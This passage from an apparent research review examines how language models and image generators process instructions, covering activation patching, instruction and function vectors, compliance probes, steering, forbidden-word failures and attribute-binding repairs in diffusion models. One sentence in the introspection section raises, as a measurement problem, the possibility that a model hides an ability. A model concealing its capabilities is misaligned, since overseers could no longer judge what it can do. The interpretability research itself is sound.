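$$\mathrm{FlipRate}_{\ell}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}^{(\ell)}_n=y^{S}_n\big],$$

where $\hat{y}^{(\ell)}_n$ is the patched model's answer to item $n$, $y^{S}_n$ is the answer that the source prompt calls for, and the bracket counts 1 when they match and 0 otherwise.

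The flip rate was high from the earliest layers to a certain depth, then fell to nearly zero. The researchers fitted a two-level step to each curve and called the last layer before the drop the instruction onset. The depth of the onset varied between tasks and models, but the same pattern appeared in all of them.

The high rate in early layers is unsurprising, because copying the vector for "fruit" there is almost the same as typing "fruit". The drop is more informative, because beyond it later tokens already hold the information they use from the keyword. Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where reading gives way to execution, but the experiment shows only that the model has finished reading the keyword by then. It may have started acting on the keyword several layers earlier. The fitting method also returns a boundary when the rate declines gradually, so finding an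 onset layer doesn't prove that the change is abrupt.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching the last token of the prompt did almost nothing before the onset and began to flip answers afterwards. By the working definition, the answer is decided at the keyword in early layers and increasingly at the last token in later ones. The flip rate at the last token never reached the keyword's level, which the researchers take as a sign of a weaker, compressed signal. The lower rate is hard to reconcile with the design of these models, because after the final layer the vector at the last position alone determines the next word. Copying that vector should therefore flip nearly every answer that the model gets right on the source prompt. The lower peak may come from a detail of the set-up, such as which token was treated as the last.

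As a control, the team also patched words from the list, and no answers changed. This result was almost certain because the list comes before the instruction, so its tokens have the same vectors in both runs and the patch replaces each vector with an identical one.

The onset stayed at about the same depth in two-step tasks, such as finding the value under a field and returning its first letter. Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that added complexity doesn't change the onset depth. But the keyword affects only the first step, so there is little reason to expect a later onset. The result doesn't show where the model carries out the second step. In most of these tasks, the keyword selects an item rather than an operation. Choosing between the first and last letter is the exception and is closer to the swaps between addition and subtraction that failed in Quirke's single-head experiments.

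### Instruction vectors form before the question arrives

When the instruction comes before the question, the model could determine the task only once the question appears, or it could form a summary of the instruction in advance. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, tested this in the OLMo-2 models, whose developers released versions from before and after instruction training. They paired tasks that used the same question with different instructions, such as giving an adjective's antonym or its comparative form.

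The researchers saved the vector at the final punctuation mark of the instruction. They then gave the model the question without the instruction, put a meaningless filler token before it, and replaced the filler's vector with the saved one. If the right answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next words, the saved vector carried usable information about the instruction.

It did, and the team calls such vectors instruction vectors. Copying the vector at one layer usually helped little, while copying it at two layers at once helped much more. On the question of whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 worked well together, as did layers 3 and 4, though each was weak alone. The combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate ones:

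$$f(x_i\cup x_j)\ \geq\ f(x_i)+f(x_j),$$

where $f$ is the improvement and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at two layers. Statistical tests supported this for every model and task.

The main measure makes such a result easier to obtain. It is the reciprocal of the answer's rank, so first place scores 1, tenth 0.1 and hundredth 0.01. Suppose the right answer starts in hundredth place, either patch alone moves it to tenth, and both together move it to first. Each patch divides the rank by ten and the pair divides it by a hundred, as independent effects would. Yet each patch alone raises the score by 0.09, while the pair raises it by 0.99. The team found the same pattern in logits, where this objection doesn't apply, although they warn that large vectors can raise every word's logit at once.

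One explanation for a real combined effect is that the instruction has no finished encoding. A patch at layer 3 supplies the instruction to the question's tokens for the next few layers. After that, the filler's vector develops without the instruction's other words to attend to, and it may drift away from what the later layers normally receive. A patch at layer 7 corrects the vector from there on but leaves the earlier layers without an instruction. The model would therefore need both patches if the early layers have to prepare the question for the later ones.

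An encoder-decoder language model, such as the complete T5, could test this explanation. Its encoder finishes before the decoder generates anything, and every decoder layer uses the encoder's final vectors, so there would be no versions from different depths to combine. Neither this team nor Pola and Balasubramanian studied such a model. In robotics, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies layer-by-layer patching to two designs that differ in a similar way. The part of GR00T N1.7 that produces movements receives language through cross-attention, while in π0.5 language and movement share joint attention.

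Simple linear accounts explain only part of how instruction vectors work. A linear probe could tell the tasks apart with more than 98 per cent accuracy across 200 rewordings of each instruction, even in models without instruction training, but this doesn't mean that the vectors' effects are additive. An experimenter who patches one layer at a time could dismiss a layer that is essential in combination with another. *SAIF* (2025) found a related difficulty when steering models towards instructions such as translation or summarisation. It had to combine several internal features with carefully chosen weights, and the output still sometimes followed the instruction only in part.

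Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced how information travels from the instruction to the answer. They approximated the 1-billion-parameter models as a collection of linear paths between tokens, followed only the connections with the most attention, and kept the paths that ranked the right answer among the top hundred words. The instruction's final punctuation mark usually started more of these paths than any other token. The exception was a two-sentence instruction, with one sentence asking whether an animal can fly and the other asking for "yes" or "no", where the full stop after the first sentence started the most paths. This suggests that the model summarises an instruction as soon as it is complete.

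The paths for different instructions seemed to use similar heads in early layers and different heads later. The team concludes that instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors", which determine the question's route through the later layers. The idea is plausible but has limited support. The reported similarity scores (0.81 to 0.91 in layers 0 and 1, and at most 0.48 in the later layers measured) compare two settings of the tracing method on the same task. The team compared different tasks mainly by looking at plots of active heads, and didn't swap the heads to see whether the operation changed.

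The patching experiments supplied an instruction where there was none, which Quirke found is much easier than overriding an explicit one. The results therefore show that the vectors can specify a task, but not that they would override a competing instruction.

### Instructions and examples use partly different heads

A user can ask for capital cities by writing an instruction or by giving examples such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago". *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the two methods produce the same internal representation of the task. The paper uses function vectors, which summarise a task by adding up the typical outputs of a few attention heads at the last token of the prompt.

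To find those heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over prompts that specified the task successfully. They then inserted that average into a prompt that gave no useful information about the task, and measured how much more probable the right answer became:

$$\mathrm{effect}(a)=P\big(y\mid\tilde{p},\,a:=\bar{a}_t\big)-P\big(y\mid\tilde{p}\big),\qquad v_t=\sum_{a\in A}\bar{a}_t.$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the uninformative prompt, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\bar{a}_t$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$. The set $A$ contains the 20 heads with the largest effects, and $v_t$ is the function vector. When examples specified the task, the uninformative prompts had shuffled answers. When an instruction specified it, they contained unrelated text or an instruction for another task.

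Across about 50 simple tasks, adding a vector derived from instructions to a bare question raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. Instructions and examples shared 7 of their top 20 attention heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Most of the heads therefore differ, but the overlap is well above chance, because these models have hundreds of heads and two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

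Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which suggests that they carry different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. The cutoff of 20 heads also makes the two methods look more distinct if the instruction is spread over many heads with similar effects. Davidson and colleagues did find that individual heads had smaller effects for instructions than for examples. They acknowledge that the method can't rule out a common representation elsewhere in the model.

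In OLMo-2, function vectors from examples were effective even before instruction training, while those from instructions improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. The final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. Vectors from fully trained models substantially raised accuracy in three models without instruction training, but hardly helped the Llama 3.2 base models.

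Davidson and colleagues found that base models can often act on a good task vector but are poor at producing one from an instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that base models already form instruction vectors and that further training teaches them to use those vectors to select a route. These findings seem to conflict, but one team measured at the end of the instruction and the other at the end of the whole prompt. Both results would make sense if further training mainly improved how the model carries the instruction from its own tokens to the position where the answer begins. Swapping the vectors between those positions in the base and further-trained versions of one model could test this.

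### Predicting whether the model will comply

If delivery or use fails, there might be signs of it before the model writes anything. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would follow the instruction. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

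The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, but little better than chance on new kinds of instruction. The models' internal states can therefore help predict when a model will break a given kind of instruction, such as a ban on commas, but these probes didn't find a general signal of compliance that also works for other kinds, such as a word limit.

Moving the internal state along the probe's direction made the models only slightly more compliant. Further analysis linked that direction to how the prompt was phrased. A probe may therefore succeed by detecting wordings that tend to cause failures, rather than a decision to obey. A companion study, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that estimating uncertainty from internal states worked somewhat better than other methods but was still inadequate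 in more complex cases.

Written reasoning isn't a dependable guide either, since a model can discuss a word limit at length and then exceed it. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) measured how closely a model's reasoning engaged with each constraint and whether the final answer met it. The average correlation between the two was 0.15 for one class of constraints, about 0.02 for those involving planning, and about −0.05 for those demanding precision. A different measure of relevance gave 0.21 for precision, so even the sign of that correlation depends on the method.

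Probes trained to predict success also don't reveal which instruction is at risk. *PRISM* (2026) sets the more specific task of listing a prompt's instructions using only the internal states recorded while the model writes its answer. An instruction recovered this way must have left some trace at the answer's token positions. That would be evidence that the instruction was delivered there, though the model might still fail to act on it.

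### Steering format and length

Steering tests whether a direction in the model can produce the behaviour, even if the prompt never requests it. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, tried this with constraints such as writing in lower case or keeping an answer short. For each format constraint, they took the average difference between internal states with and without the instruction, measured at the last token of the prompt. They scaled it to length 1 to get a direction $u$ and changed the state $x$ at one layer to

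$$\tilde{x}=x+\big(\bar{z}-x^{\top}u\big)\,u.$$

The term $x^{\top}u$ measures how far the current state lies along $u$, and $\bar{z}$ is the average of that measure when the instruction is present. The formula therefore moves the state along $u$ to that average and no further.

Without the instruction, four models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters met format constraints by chance in about 10 per cent of answers. Steering with a vector raised this to about 30 per cent, while writing the instruction in the prompt raised it to between 60 and 90 per cent. Steering therefore reproduced between a quarter and two fifths of the instruction's effect. Combining steering with the written instruction noticeably improved two of the four models.

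Length could vary continuously. In one example, the researchers asked Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, for a film plot and increased the strength of a direction for brevity:

| Steering strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The same vector also helped Phi-3 keep to explicit limits of one to five sentences. It worked poorly for an instruction to end with a particular sentence, probably because averaging over many prompts blurs the specific words each one requires. A newer benchmark, *RealControlBench* (2026), includes this problem. It tests whether steering alone can impose five kinds of constraint on answers to new questions, from lower case, which is the same for every answer, to inserting an exact string.

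Stolfo and colleagues built vectors from prompts that prohibited a word and unexpectedly found that adding them would make the word more likely. The difference between the prompts included a mention of the word, and the vectors captured that mention better than the prohibition. The researchers made the word less likely by subtracting a vector built from requests to include it.

### Forbidden words

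An ordinary written prohibition can have the same problem, because it has to name the word it forbids. Rana (2026) examined this in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, using the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model had to answer in one word, with or without an instruction not to use that answer.

Rana defined semantic pressure, $P_0$, as the probability that the model gives the target word when nothing forbids it. Sixteen answers to each prompt with the prohibition gave the following violation rates:

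| Probability without the prohibition | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

A logistic curve summarises the trend:

$$P(\text{violation})=\sigma(-2.95+2.76\,P_0),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The curve predicts about 5 per cent violations when the word is very unlikely and 45 per cent when it is almost certain, though individual prompts vary widely around it. As with the blue pizza, the prior can override the instruction. Many of these questions have no other correct one-word answer, so the model must either break the rule or answer wrongly, and some violations may reflect this conflict.

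Among prompts with $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.90 when the model complied and by 0.19 when it didn't. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, which is that the forbidden word remained the model's top choice. In failures with $P_0$ below 0.2, the prohibition instead raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average.

Attention to the instruction didn't explain the difference. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures and 93 per cent of successes. An increase in the word's probability was a better warning sign, occurring in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes. In another 40 per cent of failures, the prohibition lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the failure. In the rest, the probability changed little.

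Successes and failures begin to differ late in the network. On high-pressure prompts, the last layer's feed-forward network added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the prohibition, these contributions were nearly the same in both groups.

Rana then used activation patching on 250 prompts. At the last position before the answer, the state after one layer was replaced by the corresponding state from a run without the prohibition. The table shows how this changed the forbidden word's probability:

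| Prompts | Layers 0–17 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model had complied | less than 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Model had failed | less than 0.01 either way | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

A patch after layer 27 reproduces the answer the model gives without the prohibition, so the rise of 0.38 is the full suppression in the successful prompts. A patch after layer 25 raises the probability by at most 0.07. The last two layers can still attend to the prohibition in the prompt, and they evidently restore most of the suppression by themselves. No single layer's attention output accounts for the suppression, since replacing any one layer's output changed the probability by no more than 0.10.

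In failures, the patch lowers the word's probability because the prohibition had raised it on average in this sample. Most of that effect is already present by layers 20 to 23, so naming the word seems to strengthen it several layers before the suppression arrives.

Layers 0 to 17 may still matter even though patching them had no effect, because the patch covered only the last position and later layers could still read the prohibition at other positions. The experiment also compared prompts with and without a prohibition, so it traces whether something is forbidden but not which word. Swapping states between prompts that forbid different words would test which word is represented, and would meet the working definition more directly.

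### Thinking about a word without writing it

A model may also strongly represent a word at the user's request without writing it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked nine of Anthropic's Claude models (the newest was Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025) to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey recorded a concept vector for each word when a model was about to talk about that concept, then measured how closely the model's internal states aligned with this vector as it copied the sentence.

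All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The difference usually appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. Even when told not to think about the word, most models represented it more strongly than unrelated words, another sign that forbidding something can activate its representation. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Merely mentioning it, as in "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference between positive and negative wordings, or none.

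In Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the representation returned to the level of unrelated words by the final layer. In the Claude 3 models it stayed above that level, which Lindsey likens to an impulse to say the word. The newer models therefore seem better at separating what they represent from what they are about to write. Here the information reaches the tokens of the answer, but following the instruction correctly means keeping it out of the text. Its absence from the output alone would not show whether the model had processed it, and the same problem arises when a model might be hiding an ability.

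The experiment measured similarity to a vector but didn't remove the representation to test what depended on it. The concept could also persist at the final layer in another form, even if similarity there is low.

Other researchers have found the effect outside Claude. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* reports the same result in an open model from Google, though the difference was smaller with concept vectors than with two newer ways of reading internal states. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* repeated the test. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* compared several models and found the best control in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest. Its researchers doubt that newer models have become worse at this and suspect that the relevant processing has moved somewhere the measurement misses.

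The result also depends on which token is examined. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) gave the copying task to two unified multimodal models and turned the internal states of single text tokens into pictures. In Show-o2, 97 of the 105 successful readings of the requested object came from the word "the". In HunyuanImage-3.0, 12 of 13 came from the final full stop. The same tokens almost never showed the object when the model copied the sentence without being told to think about the object. Lindsey likewise saw brief peaks on particular tokens, so averaging over the whole sentence can make a strongly represented word look weak.

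## Choosing where to repair a prompt-following failure

The place where a model's failure is easiest to detect may not be the best place to repair it, though it is the obvious choice. In the music model Ace-Step, piano was easiest to detect in layer 22, but steering worked better in layers 7 and 8. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, tested whether the best places for detection and repair coincide in image generators. At several places in each model, they measured both how clearly a problem shows up and how much an intervention helps.

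### A score that flags unusual prompts

Wu and Summa assembled 216 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair share an object and a setting, but the object has a common attribute in one and a rare attribute in the other, as in "a studio photo of a green pear" and "a studio photo of a blue pear". Other rare combinations include a glass cat and a metallic banana.

Their stress score measures how far the encoder's vector for a whole prompt departs from what its parts would predict. For "a studio photo of a blue pizza", the researchers encode the full prompt, and also "blue", "pizza" and the surrounding phrase separately. A simple model, fitted on common prompts, then predicts the full vector from the other three. The relative error is

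$$R(p)=\frac{\lVert h(p)-\hat{h}(p_{\text{attr}},p_{\text{obj}},p_{\text{ctx}})\rVert_2}{\lVert h(p)\rVert_2+\varepsilon},$$

where $h(p)$ is the encoder's vector for the full prompt, $\hat{h}$ is the prediction, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. One version of the prediction adds up linear transformations of the three parts. A second version, called bilinear, also includes an interaction between attribute and object. The text-only score averages the two errors after putting them on a common scale:

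$$\mathrm{CSI}_{\text{text}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_{\text{lin}})+z(R_{\text{bilin}})\big],\qquad z(v)=\frac{v-m}{s}.$$

Here $m$ is the median error on common prompts, and $s$ is the median absolute deviation of those errors, a measure of spread. In an invented example with $m=0.20$ and $s=0.02$, a prompt with an error of 0.30 in both versions would score 5.

The score separated rare prompts from common ones with an AUROC of 1.000 for the encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and for the T5 encoder of Stable Diffusion 3. The task was fairly easy, since word frequency alone reached 0.79. The fitting may also have raised the score's AUROC somewhat. The prediction model was fitted on common prompts, so a word such as "metallic" could raise the error just because it was rare in those prompts. The same common prompt could also occur in several pairs, so leaving out one pair didn't always remove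 its common prompt from the fitting data.

A broader version of the index, which includes attention measurements from inside the denoiser, predicted whether the image would lack the requested attribute with an AUROC of 0.89. Wu and Summa warn against crediting this version's results to the text-only score. Among the rare prompts alone, the broader index had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the failure rate, so it does more than separate rare prompts from common ones.

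A high score doesn't show that the encoder lost the colour, because the full vector may contain "blue" in a form that the prediction model can't predict. A low score isn't always desirable either. If an encoder represented "a red dog and a white cat" as a plain sum of its words, the prediction would be perfect, but the vector would be the same if the colours were swapped.

### Normal-looking embeddings and the wrong colour

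Wu and Summa next trained small adapters to make the embeddings of rare prompts more like those of common ones. An adapter for the averaged prompt vector reduced the prediction error by 0.100, and one for individual token vectors reduced it by 0.184. Neither adapter changed the colour hit rate in the generated images, which is the share of pixels in the object's region that match the requested colour, on the seven prompts for which they could score colour.

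Two repairs had opposite effects on the same six prompts, with five seeds each. Strengthening attention to the colour word inside the denoiser raised the hit rate by 2.72 percentage points, while repairing the token embeddings lowered it by 6.80 points. Both results have a p-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can give with six prompts, which occurs only when all six change in the same direction. However, six selected prompts are weak evidence for the size of the effect elsewhere. In a run with 52 prompts, token adapters again lowered the hit rate.

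The adapters' training used no images and rewarded only resemblance to ordinary prompts. Making the vector for "a blue pizza" more ordinary may therefore make the pizza look more ordinary rather than blue.

Inside the denoiser, Wu and Summa measured how much of the colour word's attention fell on the object. The difference between common and rare prompts was largest in the last blocks of the U-Net's first half. They call these blocks the deep encoder, although they are not part of the text encoder. Interventions had a different pattern. The table compares the deep encoder with the best-performing blocks in the U-Net's second half, or decoder, and gives changes in the colour hit rate over 52 prompts:

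| Model | Blocks | Attention to the colour word boosted | All cross-attention flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Deep encoder | −0.0013 | +0.0054 |
| SDXL | Decoder | +0.0061 | −0.1338 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Deep encoder | +0.0021 | +0.0577 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Decoder | +0.0084 | +0.0207 |

Boosting the decoder added less than one percentage point, and neither gain was statistically significant after correction for testing several blocks. In SDXL, boosting the decoder worked better than boosting the deep encoder (p = 0.003), but the difference in Stable Diffusion 1.5 could be chance (p = 0.19). SDXL's decoder also received more intervention, because its group has 30 cross-attention layers and the deep encoder group has 20.

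Flattening gives "blue" and every other token the same weight. Doing this in SDXL's decoder blocks lowered the score by 13 points, so these blocks are necessary for colour, but extra attention to the colour word there hardly helped. As in the robot experiments, too little attention doesn't seem to be the problem.

Even the small gain is doubtful. The original hit rate used an object region derived from the model's own attention. In a new test of 220 prompts, the researchers took the region from separate detection and segmentation models, and SDXL's improvement over the unmodified model was no longer clear. A continuous measure of colour improved by 0.155 on the object and 0.157 in the background, so the boost may have tinted the whole picture.

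The study gives good evidence that an effective detector can be a poor guide to where to repair a failure, but much weaker evidence that the decoder is the right place to intervene. It also can't rule out repairs at the embedding, because its adapters had an objective that didn't depend on the image.

### Letting the generator train the repair

Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, also changed the embeddings but trained the change on the denoiser's own objective. They first asked whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw difficult prompts if it received better vectors. For each prompt, they froze the generator and searched for the text vectors $c$ that best helped it to denoise suitable images:

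$$c^{*}=\arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2.$$

The images $x_0$ show what the prompt describes, such as a red book and a yellow table, and the training loss is otherwise the usual one. A vision-language model scored the results by answering questions about each picture. Scores rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for colour, from 0.43 to 0.73 for texture and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shape. The generator could therefore draw many of these combinations without any change to its weights.

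This doesn't prove that CLIP had lost the information. A search for each prompt can add details that the original vectors never had, including details of the example images. A shared correction is more informative about CLIP, and the same paper tests one, called WiCLP. It computes each new token vector from the old vectors of that token and its neighbours:

$$c'_i=W^{\top}[c_{i-s};\ldots;c_{i+s}]+b.$$

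The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every prompt, $s$ sets the number of neighbours on each side, and the training loss is the one above. WiCLP raised the colour score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.377 to 0.538, while fine-tuning all of CLIP raised it only to 0.517. As with T5Gemma's larger adapter, the gain implies that the encoder's vectors already contained usable information, in this case about the pairings.

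The gains were similar in Stable Diffusion 2 (0.507 to 0.650) and SDXL (0.577 to 0.693), but Stable Diffusion 3 barely improved (0.816 to 0.821). Image quality fell slightly. FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), rose from 24.3 to 25.4 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 23.3 to 27.4 in Stable Diffusion 2. These figures come from a version that applies the correction only during early denoising, which keeps most of the benefit.

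Zarei and colleagues trained on generated images that they had selected with the same kind of score they later used for evaluation, which may inflate the results. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, human raters preferred WiCLP in 52 per cent of cases and the original in 35 per cent.

The training objective can matter more than where the repair is made. WiCLP and the failed adapters both act on the text encoder's output, but Zarei's team trained WiCLP to help the generator draw the right image, while Wu and Summa trained their adapters to produce a more typical vector.

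Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues (2026), in *ORCA*, also trained with images, but they changed the generator. They argue that T5 already preserves which attribute belongs to which object, and that ordinary diffusion training doesn't connect this information to what appears in the picture. Their extra training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORCA}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z(x)-K(\Delta_y)^{\top}h\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta_y=W z^{\text{T5}}_y-z^{\text{CLIP}}_y.$$

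The target $z(x)$ is a compressed description of the clean training image $x$, produced by DINOv2, a vision network trained without captions. The vector $h$ is the generator's internal state at an image position in a middle block. $\Delta_y$ is the difference between the CLIP and T5 vectors for the prompt $y$, after a learned matrix $W$ has converted T5's vector to CLIP's format. A small network uses this difference to choose $K$, which selects the part of the internal state that should match the target. The system drops these components after training, so generating an image takes no longer than before.

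In a 458-million-parameter transformer trained for 150,000 steps, the overall GenEval score rose from 0.191 to 0.272, and FID improved from 24.3 to 16.8. Accuracy at giving two objects their requested colours roughly tripled, from 2.3 to 6.8 per cent, but the model still failed at this more than nine times in ten. Applying the loss to the last block instead made training collapse.

Hemmat and colleagues attribute the gains in matching attributes to objects to the difference between T5 and CLIP. Replacing this difference with a fixed random input worsened FID from 17.3 to 19.5, but FID measures image quality, not whether colours are on the right objects. They trained each configuration only once, used models of at most 458 million parameters, and didn't test the method on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. ORCA is therefore an option for someone training a new model, but its value for repairing a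 large existing one is unknown.

### Editing text vectors without training

Users who can't retrain a model can still change the embeddings of a single prompt. In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked inside CLIP for signs that a concept would go missing. In prompts such as "a brown boat and a blue cat", the second object and its colour failed more often than the first. The vectors for the second object and its colour also spread their magnitude over more dimensions, which brings them closer to a direction that all CLIP vectors share.

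The researchers rotated concept vectors without changing their length. Rotating them towards the shared direction raised the share of missing concepts from 27.3 to 35.7 per cent, and rotating them away lowered it to 22.3 per cent. Random rotations of the same size had a negligible effect.

Hiding the colour word at CLIP's first attention layer raised the failure rate by 58.5 points, while hiding it at a middle layer raised it by only 1.0. This agrees with the 2023 tracing study, which found a single decisive state at the same first layer. By the middle layers, other tokens already contain the colour, so hiding the word there has little effect.

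The resulting method, TIE, makes two edits. One concentrates the vectors of diffuse concepts, and the other moves an attribute's vector $c_a$ and its object's vector $c_o$ closer together:

$$\tilde{c}_a=(1-\alpha)c_a+\alpha c_o,\qquad \tilde{c}_o=(1-\alpha)c_o+\alpha c_a.$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ is larger when the first layer's attention between the two words is weak. A similar step pushes mismatched pairs apart. In SDXL, the colour score rose from 0.594 to 0.700, and generation took 11.9 seconds instead of 9.8. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the colour score rose only from 0.784 to 0.794, and the score for spatial relations fell slightly.

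Editing only the colour word can miss colour information held in other text vectors. *Magnet* (2024) compared images after removing the colour context from the object's word vector, from the end-of-text and padding vectors, or from all of them. The end-of-text and padding vectors had a significant effect on the colour. *Padding Tone* found almost no content in the padding of Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, so the end-of-text token may account for most of this effect. TIE edits both kinds of vector.

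In joint-attention models, a repair can also act on the text vectors inside the generator. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* proposes ToRA for rare combinations, such as an Eiffel Tower made of water. Before every block at every denoising step, ToRA finds the main directions in which the prompt's token vectors differ and multiplies the variation along them by 1.3, which spreads the vectors further apart. Smaller and larger factors worked less well.

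Spreading alone moved the vectors away from the prompt's meaning for about a quarter of the 500 seeds tested, and those images often lacked the rare feature. ToRA therefore also rotates the remaining, weaker directions towards the difference between the prompt's vectors and those of an empty prompt. On RareBench, a test of unusual prompts, the score for unusual properties rose from 49.4 to 89.8 in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 58.1 to 79.2 in FLUX.1-dev.

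The paper's results for FLUX.1-dev on common prompts are mixed, although it describes improvements in every category. On GenEval, position accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.39, but accuracy on single colours fell from 0.79 to 0.70. A repair for unusual prompts, such as blue pizzas, could therefore make ordinary colour prompts less reliable.

### Correcting the picture as it forms

A third group of methods intervenes during denoising. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, addressed prompts whose objects go missing. Their method requires every object word to have a high attention weight somewhere in the image:

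$$\mathcal{L}=\max_{s}\Big(1-\max_{i}A_t^{s}[i]\Big),\qquad z'_t=z_t-\alpha_t\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}.$$

Here $A_t^s[i]$ is the smoothed attention weight of object word $s$ at image position $i$. The loss depends on the most neglected word, and the second formula nudges the developing image $z_t$ to reduce the loss. The method does this in the first 25 of 50 steps because later steps no longer move objects.

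In a study, 65 respondents chose Attend-and-Excite over Stable Diffusion and two other methods 77 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of prompt. Too many of its updates can make the image incoherent by pushing it outside what the model has learned to denoise. Unusual pairings, such as an elephant with a sombrero, sometimes looked less realistic.

Attend-and-Excite only indirectly affects which colour an object gets. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) introduced SynGen, which targets this directly. A grammar parser matches each adjective to its noun, and the loss rewards overlap between the pair's attention maps and penalises overlap with those of unrelated words. On simple prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of attributes that appeared on the right object rose from 59 to 95 per cent. On natural captions with several colours,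 it rose from 53 to 64 per cent. Intervening beyond the first 25 steps blurred the images.

Neither Attend-and-Excite nor SynGen helped when Hong and colleagues adapted them to SDXL. The colour score was 0.594 without them, 0.593 with Attend-and-Excite and 0.595 with SynGen. Attend-and-Excite took more than six times as long as normal generation, and SynGen more than twice as long. The original methods weren't designed for SDXL, and scores this close suggest that the adapted versions hardly changed the pictures. Wu and Summa predict that limiting such methods to decoder blocks would preserve or improve their results, but they didn't test this.

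Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, found a case where a failure can be detected and repaired in the same place. They trained probes on the key vectors of object words in FLUX.1-dev to predict whether the object would appear in the finished image. The probe on the best attention head was 91 per cent accurate, and probes on 300 of the 1,368 heads exceeded 80 per cent. Accuracy was near chance in the first layers because the text vectors had not yet received enough information from the image.

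For each head, the researchers took the average key vector for objects that didn't appear and subtracted the average for objects that did. They then added this difference, at a chosen strength, to the object's key vector in the 300 best heads during the first 15 of 30 steps. The addition makes the object seem more absent than it is, and the generator compensates by drawing it. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect, so a repair that pushed the vector towards "present" would have made things worse.

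| Heads changed in FLUX.1-dev | All objects present, two requested | All objects present, six requested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 300 with the most accurate probes | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 300 at random | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 300 with the least accurate probes | 0.81 | 0.15 |

Here probe accuracy was a good guide to where to intervene. It is less clear that the direction matters, since adding a random direction in the best heads also raised the six-object score, to 0.30. A test on 100 failed images gives stronger evidence. Applying the change to a missing object's word restored that object in 70 cases, while applying it to the words of objects already present did so in only 14.

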